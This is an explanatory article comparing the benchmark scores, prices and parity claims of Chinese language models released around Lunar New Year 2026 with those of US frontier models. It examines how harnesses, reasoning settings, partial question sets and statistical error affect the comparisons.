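# How China's Lunar New Year 2026 AI Models Scored Against US Frontier Models

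## The models released around Lunar New Year 2026 and their US rivals

Between 27 January and 16 February 2026, six Chinese companies released new flagship large language models, AI systems that write text and code and can operate software for a user. The companies were Moonshot AI, StepFun, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba. Several published tables in which their new model equalled or beat the leading American models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A parity claim is a developer's statement that its model equals or beats a named rival, overall or on a named test.

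The evidence for such claims comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run them on their own models before launch. Outsiders can later run the same benchmarks or write new ones that no developer has seen, and their results sometimes differ from those the developers published at launch.

The labs hurried because the holiday began on 17 February and they expected DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model had caused a worldwide stir in January 2025, to release its V4 before then, according to the newsletter Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026); V4 came only in April. The rumour had something behind it. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference reported that DeepSeek was quietly testing a version of its app that could take in one million tokens at a time, up from 128,000. (A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less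 than a word.)

### The Chinese releases

Prices in the table are in US dollars per million tokens, first for text a customer sends to the model and then for text the model generates.

| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | Parameters, total / active | Weights | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 1.04 trillion / 32 billion | open | $0.60 / $3.00 |
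| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 1 February | 196 billion / 11 billion | open | – |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 11 February | 744 billion / 40 billion | open | $1.00 / $3.20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February | 230 billion / 10 billion | open | $0.15 / $1.20 |
| Doubao 2.0 (Seed2.0 Pro) | ByteDance | 14 February | undisclosed | closed | $0.47 / $2.37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | about 16 February | 397 billion / 17 billion | open | about $0.12 / $0.70 in mainland China |

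Five of the six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. ByteDance sells Seed2.0 Pro only as a service. Its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) offers the model through the company's Doubao app and a paid API for programmers. Outside testers can rerun an open-weight model long after its developer stops offering it. Moonshot AI closed its K2 series to new customers on 31 October 2026 and plans to retire it by the end of December, but the K2.5 weights will still work for those who have them. Few people have the hardware, though. *GLM-5*, an article by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that GLM-5 needs at least eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips even in compressed form. Most users and many testers therefore use even the open models on someone else's servers.

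All five open models have two parameter counts, total and active, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Most of the parameters sit in separate groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of these for each token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which also gives the sizes of Step 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5. The total count determines how much memory a model takes up, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token needs. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion (*GLM-5*, Zhipu's 2026 technical report with Tsinghua University), MiniMax's model has 9.8 billion out of 229.9 billion (SemiAnalysis, *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks*), and Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion (Recode China AI). Across the five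 models, the active share ranges from 3 to 6 percent, which is one reason they are cheap to run.

Release dates vary slightly between sources. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, noted Moonshot's release on the day it happened. Raschka dates GLM-5 to 12 February and Qwen3.5 to 15 February, but Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* dates Qwen3.5 to 16 February, and SemiAnalysis mentions a tracker that dates it to 17 February. GLM-5 was in public use before its launch, under the name Pony Alpha. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to many companies' models, began offering it anonymously and for free on 6 February, and it processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. Users correctly guessed that it came from Zhipu.

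The prices depend on caching, speed and input length. According to Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing*, the listed input rate applies only to text that the company's servers have not recently processed; repeated text costs $0.10. Zhipu's *Pricing* page lists a similar discount. MiniMax sells M2.5 at two speeds, and the table shows the price of the slower version. The faster one, M2.5-Lightning, costs twice as much for the same capability. ByteDance prices its model in yuan and by input length. The Chinese news site Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* (2026) lists ¥3.2 and ¥16 for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

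Alibaba's case is more complicated because the company sells its model under another name. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announced the downloadable Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version, which adds a one-million-token window and built-in tools. The price is for Qwen3.5-Plus, which costs $0.40 and $2.40 on OpenRouter, more than three times as much as in mainland China. A tester who reports a score for "Qwen3.5" may have run either version, and the two may score differently on tasks that involve tools or very long inputs.

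Even at the higher price, all of these models cost much less than the American ones. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* lists GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, and Gemini 3 Pro at $2 to $4 and $12 to $18. Output from Opus 4.5 costs nearly eight times as much as output from GLM-5 and more than ten times as much as output from Seed2.0 Pro. These are prices per token, so a model that generates three times as much text to reach an answer loses much of the saving.

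### The US releases, and which of them the launch tables used

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. These three were the standard rivals when the Chinese releases began. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised programming model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's cheaper middle range, followed on 17 February, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February.

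Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* compared its model with GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 27 January, when those were the strongest models the three US companies sold. Zhipu used the same three on 11 February and, as Hugging Face pointed out, left out Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been released six days earlier. The later *GLM-5* report includes a score recorded on 15 February, but its main table still uses the older models. Claude Opus 4.6 appears only in a separate table of results from SWE-rebench, an outside coding test. On 14 February, ByteDance compared its model with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to TechNode. Only MiniMax used one of the newer US models at launch. Its post of 12 February compared M2.5 with Opus 4.6, at least on speed and cost, and put M2.5's cost per task at a tenth of Opus 4.6's.

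Zhipu may have kept the older set of rivals for lack of time, since its main table has 21 rows of scores for seven models, and it could not have redone that in six days when it had to produce some of the scores itself. By 19 February each of the three original rivals had a successor, if one counts the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex, so "level with the US frontier" could be true of a model in January and false three weeks later without any change in the model. The claim also tends to change as others repeat it. Raschka wrote that GLM-5 had appeared to be on par at its release with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but Zhipu had compared it with Opus 4.5. (He added that benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to real use.) Readers therefore need a date and the rival's exact version number to check a parity claim.

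### What goes into a score

Even the same version of a model can get quite different scores on the same test. Much of the difference comes from the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the program that gives a model tools, instructions and limits during a test. A language model by itself only produces text. In a coding test, the harness sends it a description of a software fault and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file, and the harness runs the command and sends back the result. This repeats until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. The benchmark then runs its checks. For its coding scores, Moonshot AI wrote its own harness with six tools: one to run shell commands, four to create, view and edit files, and one to submit the result. Zhipu used OpenHands, a publicly available harness, with instructions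 tailored to GLM-5.

The *GLM-5* report shows how much a score can depend on the harness. Zhipu ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with two harnesses: Terminus-2, the benchmark's default, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Zhipu's previous model, GLM-4.7, scored 41.0 percent with Terminus-2 and 32.8 percent with Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3 and 46.4 percent. GLM-4.7 therefore leads by 1.7 points with Terminus-2 but trails by 13.6 with Claude Code. Since neither harness is the single correct choice, a fair report of a score has to name the one used.

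Reasoning effort is a setting, with values such as medium, high, xhigh and max, that controls how much intermediate text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. More of this "thinking" costs more and usually helps on hard questions, but Moonshot AI got its best results on the SWE-bench family of coding tests with Kimi K2.5's thinking mode switched off. Moonshot tested GPT-5.2 at xhigh, Gemini 3 Pro at a high thinking level and Claude Opus 4.5 with what Anthropic calls extended thinking, but there is no common scale for comparing different companies' settings.

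Readers comparing launch tables can easily confuse the effects of harness and effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ByteDance's table, as The Decoder reproduced it, lists GPT-5.2 at 62.4 percent with high effort, while Zhipu's lists it at 54.0 percent with xhigh, the higher setting. Extra thinking would not normally lower the score by eight points, so the figures probably come from different harnesses or time limits. A Chinese model scoring 58 percent would rank above GPT-5.2 in Zhipu's table but below it in ByteDance's.

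### Pass rates, Elo scores and chance

Coding tests usually report the resolved rate, the share of problems for which the model's change passes all the required tests. Some testers let the model attempt every problem five times, then report the average resolved rate along with pass@5, the share of problems it solved at least once. The two measures can rank models differently. The *GLM-5* report reproduces SWE-rebench's results on problems for January 2026, where GLM-5 had a higher resolved rate than GLM-4.7 (42.1 against 41.3 percent) but a lower pass@5 (50.0 against 56.3 percent). GLM-4.7 solved more of the problems at least once, but less consistently. The resolved rate is more useful to someone who wants a working repair on the first try, since benefiting from a higher pass@5 requires somebody to tell which of the five attempts was good.

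Where no test can settle whether an answer is right, evaluators compare answers in pairs and compute an Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess. In the usual form, if two models have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A 100-point lead means that the higher-rated model wins about 64 percent of the time, a 50-point lead about 57 percent, and a 10-point lead a little over 51 percent. Only differences within the same leaderboard are meaningful, so a rating of 1,400 from users' votes on chatbot answers has no relation to a rating of 1,400 from comparisons of office documents.

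All these figures contain some luck, and the standard error gives its typical size. For a pass rate p on n problems, the part that comes from the choice of problems is roughly

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that many launch tables include, has 500 problems. If a model solves 75 percent of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 2 points. On a test with only 57 problems, a score of 63 percent has a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37 / 57), or about 6 points. As a rule of thumb, the score a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems is within two standard errors of its measured score about 95 percent of the time. That range is 71 to 79 percent for the SWE-bench Verified score and roughly 50 to 76 percent for the score on the smaller test.

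The difference between two models' scores contains chance error from both. If those errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large as that of a single score, close to 3 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and 9 on the set of 57. The true figure is usually somewhat smaller, because both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail the same hard ones. Even so, chance could easily produce a lead of one or two points on SWE-bench Verified.

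SWE-rebench gives GLM-5's resolved rate a standard error of 1.21 points. Its pass@5 percentages for January all fit a set of 48 problems, and with so few, the choice of problems alone would contribute an error of six or seven points. The 1.21 figure can therefore only describe how much the result varies when the same model attempts the same problems again. It is suitable for judging whether a rerun would reproduce the score, but far too small for judging whether one model is better than another at repairing software in general. On a set of 48, the pass@5 scores correspond to 24 problems solved by GLM-5 and 27 by its predecessor.

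## What the Chinese developers reported

The developers' claims of parity with US models varied in scope. Zhipu's *GLM-5* called the model "comparable" on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and better than Gemini 3 Pro. The introduction to ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) described Seed2.0 Pro as "on par with leading international frontier models" on standard benchmarks, but also listed areas where it was clearly behind. Moonshot AI's launch post for Kimi K2.5 claimed only "strong performance at a fraction of the cost" on three named tests. MiniMax reported that M2.5 scored 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, effectively tied with GPT-5.2 at 80.0 and Opus 4.5 at 80.9.

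The table below shows the scores, in percent, that Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance published for their own models and for the US models. Where a US model has two scores, the first is Zhipu's (or Moonshot's, if Zhipu did not report the test) and the second is ByteDance's. The three companies' tables do not include MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen3.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Seed2.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
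|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 77.5 / 74.0 | 72.0 / 68.8 | 65.0 / 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.7 | – | 46.9 | 55.4 | 55.6 | – / 49.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 59.3 / 60.2 | 54.0 / 62.4 | 54.2 / 56.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, no tools | 31.5 | 30.5 | 32.4 | 28.4 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 33.3 |
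| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 50.2 (text only: 51.8) | 50.4 (text only) | 54.2 (text only) | 43.4 / 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 / 46.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.6 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 87.0 / 86.9 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 82.5 | 89.3 | 78.5 / 72.6 | 86.3 / 86.6 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 36.9 | – | 36.0 | 44.1 / 48.6 | 38.9 / 36.8 | 72.1 |
| MathVision | 84.2 | – | 88.8 | 77.1 / 74.3 | 83.0 / 86.8 | 86.1 |

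The three SWE-bench tests require changes to real software projects. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall. IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad mathematics problems with short answers, and MathVision has mathematics problems with pictures.

All three developers give the same SWE-bench Verified scores for the US models, probably because they copied them from the US companies' announcements. On other tests, a US model's score can differ by several points between the developers' tables, sometimes enough to change which model scores higher. Zhipu lists Gemini 3 Pro at 65.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which puts GLM-5 more than eight points ahead. With ByteDance's figure of 72.7 percent, the lead would be 0.6 points. On MathVision, Kimi K2.5 beats GPT-5.2 in Moonshot's table but would lose to it with ByteDance's figure for GPT-5.2.

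The companies had different rules for reporting rivals' scores. Moonshot AI used public scores where it could find them and ran the remaining tests itself, marking its own runs with an asterisk. ByteDance also ran rivals' models on its agent tests, and listed the higher score when its result differed from the official one. For example, its main column lists Opus 4.5 at 76.1 percent on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, but the model scored 41.6 percent under ByteDance's own settings.

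A company's tests of a rival's model can produce misleading scores even when done in good faith. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Moonshot measured 8.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 20.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 63.3 for its own Kimi K2.5. A gap that large may come from how Moonshot connected the two rival models to the test. The published score for Opus 4.5 is 66.3, three points above K2.5.

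### GLM-5 and the average of eight tests

Zhipu's claim of general parity refers to eight benchmarks. Three test coding (Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual), and the other five are Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp, τ²-Bench, MCP-Atlas and Vending-Bench 2. Vending-Bench 2 is scored as a bank balance in dollars, so it is left out of the averages here. Across the other seven, GLM-5 has an unweighted average of 70.2 percent, slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 at 68.0, GPT-5.2 at 67.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 65.4. These averages use the rows of Zhipu's main table in which models had tools for Humanity's Last Exam and context management for BrowseComp.

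However, GLM-5's lead depends on two of the seven tests, Humanity's Last Exam with tools and BrowseComp (a web search test), where it is well ahead. Without them, Opus 4.5 leads with 74.9 percent, followed by GLM-5 with 73.0, GPT-5.2 with 71.9 and Gemini 3 Pro with 70.5. GLM-5's margin over Gemini 3 Pro shrinks further if ByteDance's higher figure for Gemini on SWE-bench Multilingual is used.

GLM-5 beats every US model listed in only three of the full table's 21 rows: Humanity's Last Exam with tools and the two versions of BrowseComp. It comes second or third in most of the others, and which US models beat it varies by row. On GPQA Diamond it trails all three, with 86.0 percent against 87.0 to 92.4. Zhipu's claim is therefore reasonable for an average of selected tests, but it would be wrong to take it to mean that GLM-5 matches the best US model on each kind of task.

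Zhipu also built its own programming test, CC-Bench-V2, and published the results even though they were less flattering. The part on building web pages and applications has 220 tasks, each with a checklist of things the finished product must do. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each product by opening it in a browser, clicking through it and marking each item as passed or failed. Zhipu compared these marks with human experts' marks on 130 items and found that 94 percent matched.

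GLM-5 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on individual checklist items, passing 77.1 percent against 74.3 for projects in the Vue framework and 71.0 against 70.7 in React. But it passed every item on a project's checklist less often, in 32.7 percent of Vue projects against 46.9 for Opus 4.5, and in 38.9 percent of plain HTML projects against 52.2. On 85 server-side programming tasks, GLM-5 scored 25.8 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 26.9, a difference of about one task.

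The gap was larger on chains of related changes to the same project, where a model has to build on its own earlier work. Opus 4.5 completed 61.6 percent of these tasks and GLM-5 completed 52.3 percent. Zhipu acknowledged a "significant gap" here and attributed it to accumulating errors, since a poor edit at one step can break the tests at a later one. This evidence deserves some weight because a developer has little reason to design a test on which its own model loses.

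### Kimi K2.5's strengths in search and vision

Moonshot claims in the abstract of its technical report that Kimi K2.5 achieves state-of-the-art results in coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks. The main table supports this much better in some areas than in others. K2.5 leads the US models on none of the nine coding tests. It is second on four, including SWE-bench Multilingual, and trails every US model listed on SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SciCode and PaperBench. In the introduction, Moonshot attributes the state-of-the-art software engineering results to its internal evaluations.

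K2.5 leads in one of the ten reasoning and general knowledge comparisons, Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 96.1 percent, ahead of Opus 4.5 (92.8) and Gemini 3 Pro (95.0) but behind GPT-5.2 (100). The AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth more than three percentage points, and these models solve nearly all of them, so the test cannot separate the best models.

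The results for images and video are stronger. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that K2.5 had the highest score on nine of 17 such benchmarks. The table in Moonshot AI's report has 21 image and video rows, and K2.5 is alone in first place on nine of them. Four of those leads are 0.3 points or less, such as its 70.4 percent on MotionBench against Gemini 3 Pro's 70.3. The margins are wider on tests such as InfoVQA and LVBench, which have questions about infographics and long videos, respectively.

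Outside testing gives some support to the vision results. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 75 percent for K2.5 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, and described it as in line with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 and slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot reported 78.5 percent for K2.5 and 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so the model's position is roughly the same in both sets of results.

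Moonshot sometimes claimed more in its report than its results supported. It wrote that K2.5 was "substantially ahead of competing models" on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, where the model scored 9 percent without tools and 11 percent with them. In the report's own table, GPT-5.2 also scored 9 percent without tools, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 percent with them.

### Seed2.0 Pro and the gaps ByteDance admitted

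ByteDance published far more scores than the other developers. Its model card compares Seed2.0 Pro with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 on well over a hundred tests. Seed2.0 Pro did best on mathematics and vision and worst on large programming tasks and factual recall.

In mathematics, Seed2.0 Pro scored close to GPT-5.2 and usually ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5. It scored 98.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 99.0 for GPT-5.2, and 94.2 percent on the 2026 edition, compared with 97.5. Its 89.3 percent on IMO-AnswerBench is the highest in the table, nearly three points above GPT-5.2. On MathArena Apex, a much harder collection on which no model reached 25 percent, it scored 20.3, between GPT-5.2's 18.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5. In competitive programming, its Codeforces rating was 3020, compared with 3148 for GPT-5.2 and 2726 for Gemini 3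 Pro.

ByteDance also reported gold-medal scores on full olympiad papers from 2025. Seed2.0 Pro earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the gold threshold, and 114 of 126 at China's national olympiad, where gold required 87. It also proved 35.5 percent of 200 problems drawn from the Putnam university contest within eight attempts, against 26.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Putnam proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so this result is harder to dispute than an essay mark.

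ByteDance's best case for parity or better is in vision. Seed2.0 Pro beats all three US flagships on 31 of the card's 52 rows of image tests and ties the best of them on two. Some leads are large. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, it scores 60.6 percent, against 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 37.4 for GPT-5.2. On VLMsAreBiased, which checks whether a model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge, it scores 77.4, against 50.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 28.0 for GPT-5.2. The main exceptions are visual versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, where GPT-5.2 leads, and some science tests, where Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4.5 leads.

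Several of these leads held after the next US releases. A later table from ByteDance's model team, Seed, compares the February version of Seed2.0 Pro with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seed2.0 Pro still led on WorldVQA, which tests knowledge of things shown in pictures, and on BabyVision, where it scored 60.6 percent against 53.4 for GPT-5.4 and 54.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It no longer led on MathVision, where it scored 88.8 against 90.6 for GPT-5.4 and 89.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are ByteDance's own measurements, but they suggest that the model's advantage in basic perception did not come only from comparing it with older models.

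ByteDance conceded "considerable gaps with Claude in terms of coding" and gave two examples. In SWE-Evo, a model must upgrade a software library to a new version using only the release notes, which can involve many connected changes. Seed2.0 Pro completed 8.5 percent of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27.1 percent. In NL2Repo-Bench, a model must build a complete Python library from a written specification, starting with an empty folder. Seed2.0 Pro scored 27.9 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 43.2 percent.

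Seed2.0 Pro trailed GPT-5.2 on NL2Repo-Bench by even more than it trailed Claude. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3, but ByteDance mentioned only the gap to Claude. ByteDance built this benchmark itself, so an unfamiliar test format cannot explain the poor result. On a stricter measure, apparently the share of libraries that worked completely at the first attempt, Seed2.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 each scored 3 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 8 percent, so none of them could do the job reliably.

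The weakness extends beyond the two examples. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, Seed2.0 Pro scored 46.9 percent, against 55.6 for GPT-5.2 and 55.4 for Opus 4.5. It trailed all three US flagships on six of the card's twelve coding-agent tests and led on one, a spreadsheet-editing test. The model looks much closer to the frontier on SWE-bench Verified alone, where it scored 76.5 percent, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro.

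ByteDance also conceded "relatively obvious gaps with Gemini" in rare knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, Seed2.0 Pro answered 36.0 percent of the questions correctly, about the same as GPT-5.2 (36.8 percent) but half as many as Gemini 3 Pro (72.1 percent). On SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, Seed2.0 Pro trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only five points and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2.

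ByteDance gave less attention to some of Seed2.0 Pro's weaknesses. The model scored 71.2 percent on FactScore, which measures how much of a model's longer writing is factually accurate, while the US models all scored above 90. ByteDance called its model's resistance to factual errors "competitive". On MRCR, where a model must find several similar items in a very long text, Seed2.0 Pro scored 54.0 against GPT-5.2's 89.4. The company argued that such gaps had little effect on users.

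The card's text also contradicts its tables in places. ByteDance wrote that Seed2.0 Pro leads on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but the model scored 57.7 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3. ByteDance also praised "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo", where Seed2.0 Pro had the lowest score of the five models compared. The tables disagree with each other in places too. Seed2.0 Pro has 48.5 percent on SciCode, a scientific programming test, in one table and 52.1 in another. The numbers for a single test are uncertain by at least a few points, and the summaries in the text are less reliable than the tables.

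ByteDance's launch post, a shorter account for the public, put the main claim more favourably, calling the model's overall performance in science "on par with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2". It briefly conceded that the model had room for improvement on some difficult benchmarks compared with top global models, but named no rival there. It did not say how far behind the model was in building software.

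### Humanity's Last Exam: different questions for different models

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, some with images, written by specialists in many academic fields. Developers report scores with or without tools. Without tools, a model has to rely on its training and its own reasoning. With tools, it can typically search the web and run calculations, so the score also depends on how well it searches and on the harness.

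Zhipu's table lists GLM-5 at 50.4 percent with tools, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (45.8), GPT-5.2 (45.5) and Opus 4.5 (43.4). But *GLM-5* states that Zhipu tested its model only on the text questions, and an asterisk marks the three US scores as results on the full set. The 4.6-point lead over Gemini therefore compares scores on partly different sets of questions.

Moonshot's results give an idea of how much this matters, because Moonshot AI reported the parts separately. With tools, Kimi K2.5 scored 51.8 percent on the text questions, 39.8 on those with images and 50.2 on the whole exam. From these figures, the image questions make up about 13 percent of the total:

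(51.8 − 50.2) / (51.8 − 39.8) ≈ 0.13.

Leaving out the image questions raises the score of K2.5, which can process images, by only 1.6 points. If the US models gained about as much, GLM-5 would still lead Gemini 3 Pro by about three points on the text questions. The effect is much larger for a model that cannot process images. If it scored 50.4 on the text questions and zero on the image questions, it would get about 44 on the full exam, level with Opus 4.5 and behind the other two.

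K2.5's own score of 50.2 percent is easier to compare with those of its US rivals, because all of them cover the full question set. It is 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Like Zhipu, ByteDance may have compared its model's text-only score with rivals' full-set scores, but it didn't mark the difference. *Seed2.0 Model Card* gives Seed2.0 Pro 54.2 percent with tools in the row "HLE-text", against 45.5 for GPT-5.2 and 43.2 for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 figures match the full-set scores in Moonshot's table. After researchers complained about wrong or unclear questions in the exam, ByteDance also made a smaller version, for which its experts kept only questions with a clear answer they could confirm. On this version Seed2.0 Pro scored 73.6 percent, GPT-5.2 68.5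 and Gemini 3 Pro 67.5, so Seed2.0 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from nearly nine points to about five. The much higher scores suggest that faulty questions lower every model's score on the original exam, although the experts may also have kept easier questions.

The order changes without tools. On the text questions, Zhipu reports 30.5 percent for GLM-5, 28.4 for Opus 4.5, 35.4 for GPT-5.2 and 37.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 gain about 20 points from tools. On the full set, Moonshot's figures imply gains of 12 points for Opus 4.5, 11 for GPT-5.2 and 8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Chinese models may be better at searching, which would fit their strong results on other search tests. But the US scores with tools were already public, and other people had produced them with different tools and limits, which may explain part of the difference. The results without tools better reflect what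 the models know and how well they reason, and on those GLM-5 is five to seven points behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Even that comparison depends on whose scores are used. ByteDance reported lower scores than Zhipu for all three US models on the text questions without tools: 29.9 percent for GPT-5.2, 23.7 for Opus 4.5 and 33.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Seed2.0 Pro's 32.4 percent looks about level with the best of them, but by Zhipu's figures it would be three points behind GPT-5.2 and nearly five behind Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance ran GPT-5.2 at high effort and Zhipu ran it at xhigh, which may explain some of the difference in that model's scores, but Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 also scored four to five points lower in ByteDance's results.

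### Terminal-Bench 2.0: two scores for GPT-5.2

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as recovering a cipher's key. Zhipu reported a score of 54.0 percent for GPT-5.2, while ByteDance reported 62.4. GLM-5 scored 56.2 percent and Seed2.0 Pro 55.8, so both beat GPT-5.2 by about two points on Zhipu's figure but trail it by more than six on ByteDance's.

Zhipu and ByteDance both name Terminus-2 as their harness. Zhipu uses the name as its row label, and ByteDance has a footnote, "Using Terminus2", in both *Seed2.0 Model Card* and the product page, *Seed2.0*. But the model card's methods section says that ByteDance adapted the tasks to its "internal agent framework", so it may have run Terminus-2 inside its own system or changed it in some way. Oddly, the lower score is the one at the higher effort setting.

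Zhipu probably took the 54.0 from a public source, because Moonshot AI's table from two weeks earlier lists the same number without the asterisk that marks Moonshot's own runs. The test conditions Zhipu describes, including a two-hour limit and up to 16 processors, may therefore apply only to GLM-5. ByteDance's 62.4 could be an official figure or its own result, because the company used whichever was higher.

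ByteDance left out three tasks because of network restrictions and security concerns, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if GPT-5.2 had failed all three, removing them would have raised its score only from 54.0 to 55.9 percent. ByteDance also says it fixed broken environments in its agent tests and had software packages load from its own servers, so that fewer runs would fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If these repairs had made the test much easier, the other US models would probably have benefited too. But Opus 4.5 scored only 0.9 points higher in ByteDance's table than in Zhipu's, and Gemini 3 Pro 2.7 points higher, compared with 8.4 for GPT-5.2.

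A time limit is a plausible remaining cause. GPT-5.2 thinks longer before each command at xhigh than at high, so under a strict limit it could run out of time on tasks it would finish at high. Neither company published enough detail about the GPT-5.2 runs to confirm this. In any case, the claim that GLM-5 beats GPT-5.2 on this test is weak. With 89 tasks, a single score near 55 percent has a standard error of about five points, so a two-point lead would mean little even if both models had run under the same conditions.

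Zhipu also wrote that GLM-5 was comparable to Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and better once ambiguous instructions had been fixed. The claim that it was better is unsupported, because it compares scores from different versions of the benchmark. GLM-5 scored 60.7 percent with Terminus-2 on the corrected version, while the 59.3 percent for Opus 4.5 comes from the original. The table has no score for Opus 4.5 on the corrected version. The corrections raised GLM-5's score by 4.5 points and might have raised Opus 4.5's by as much.

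### General parity, named tests and price

Zhipu and ByteDance claimed that their models generally matched the US models, and both qualified the claim. Zhipu's average puts GLM-5 in the same range as the three US models, but that average depends heavily on search and tool use, and Opus 4.5 leads on complete projects in Zhipu's own programming test. ByteDance's claim holds for mathematics and much of vision, but the scores in its own model card contradict it for large programming jobs and, against Gemini 3 Pro, for factual recall.

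Claims about named tests are easier to check. If outsiders can reproduce MiniMax's 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 is on par with the US models on that benchmark, but the score doesn't show what else it can do. Moonshot's own figures give good support to its claim that K2.5 leads the three US models on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, because all four models have scores on the full set of questions. ByteDance leads on many image tests, and a few of those leads are too large for small differences in settings to explain.

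Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance also offered similar performance at a lower price, which can be a good bargain even if the model is somewhat worse. ByteDance said its prices were lower by "approximately an order of magnitude". That is accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which costs more than ten times as much as Seed2.0 Pro for both input and output. The gap is smaller for the other two models. GPT-5.2 costs about four times as much for input and six times as much for output, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its lower rate, costs about four times as much for input and five times as much for output.

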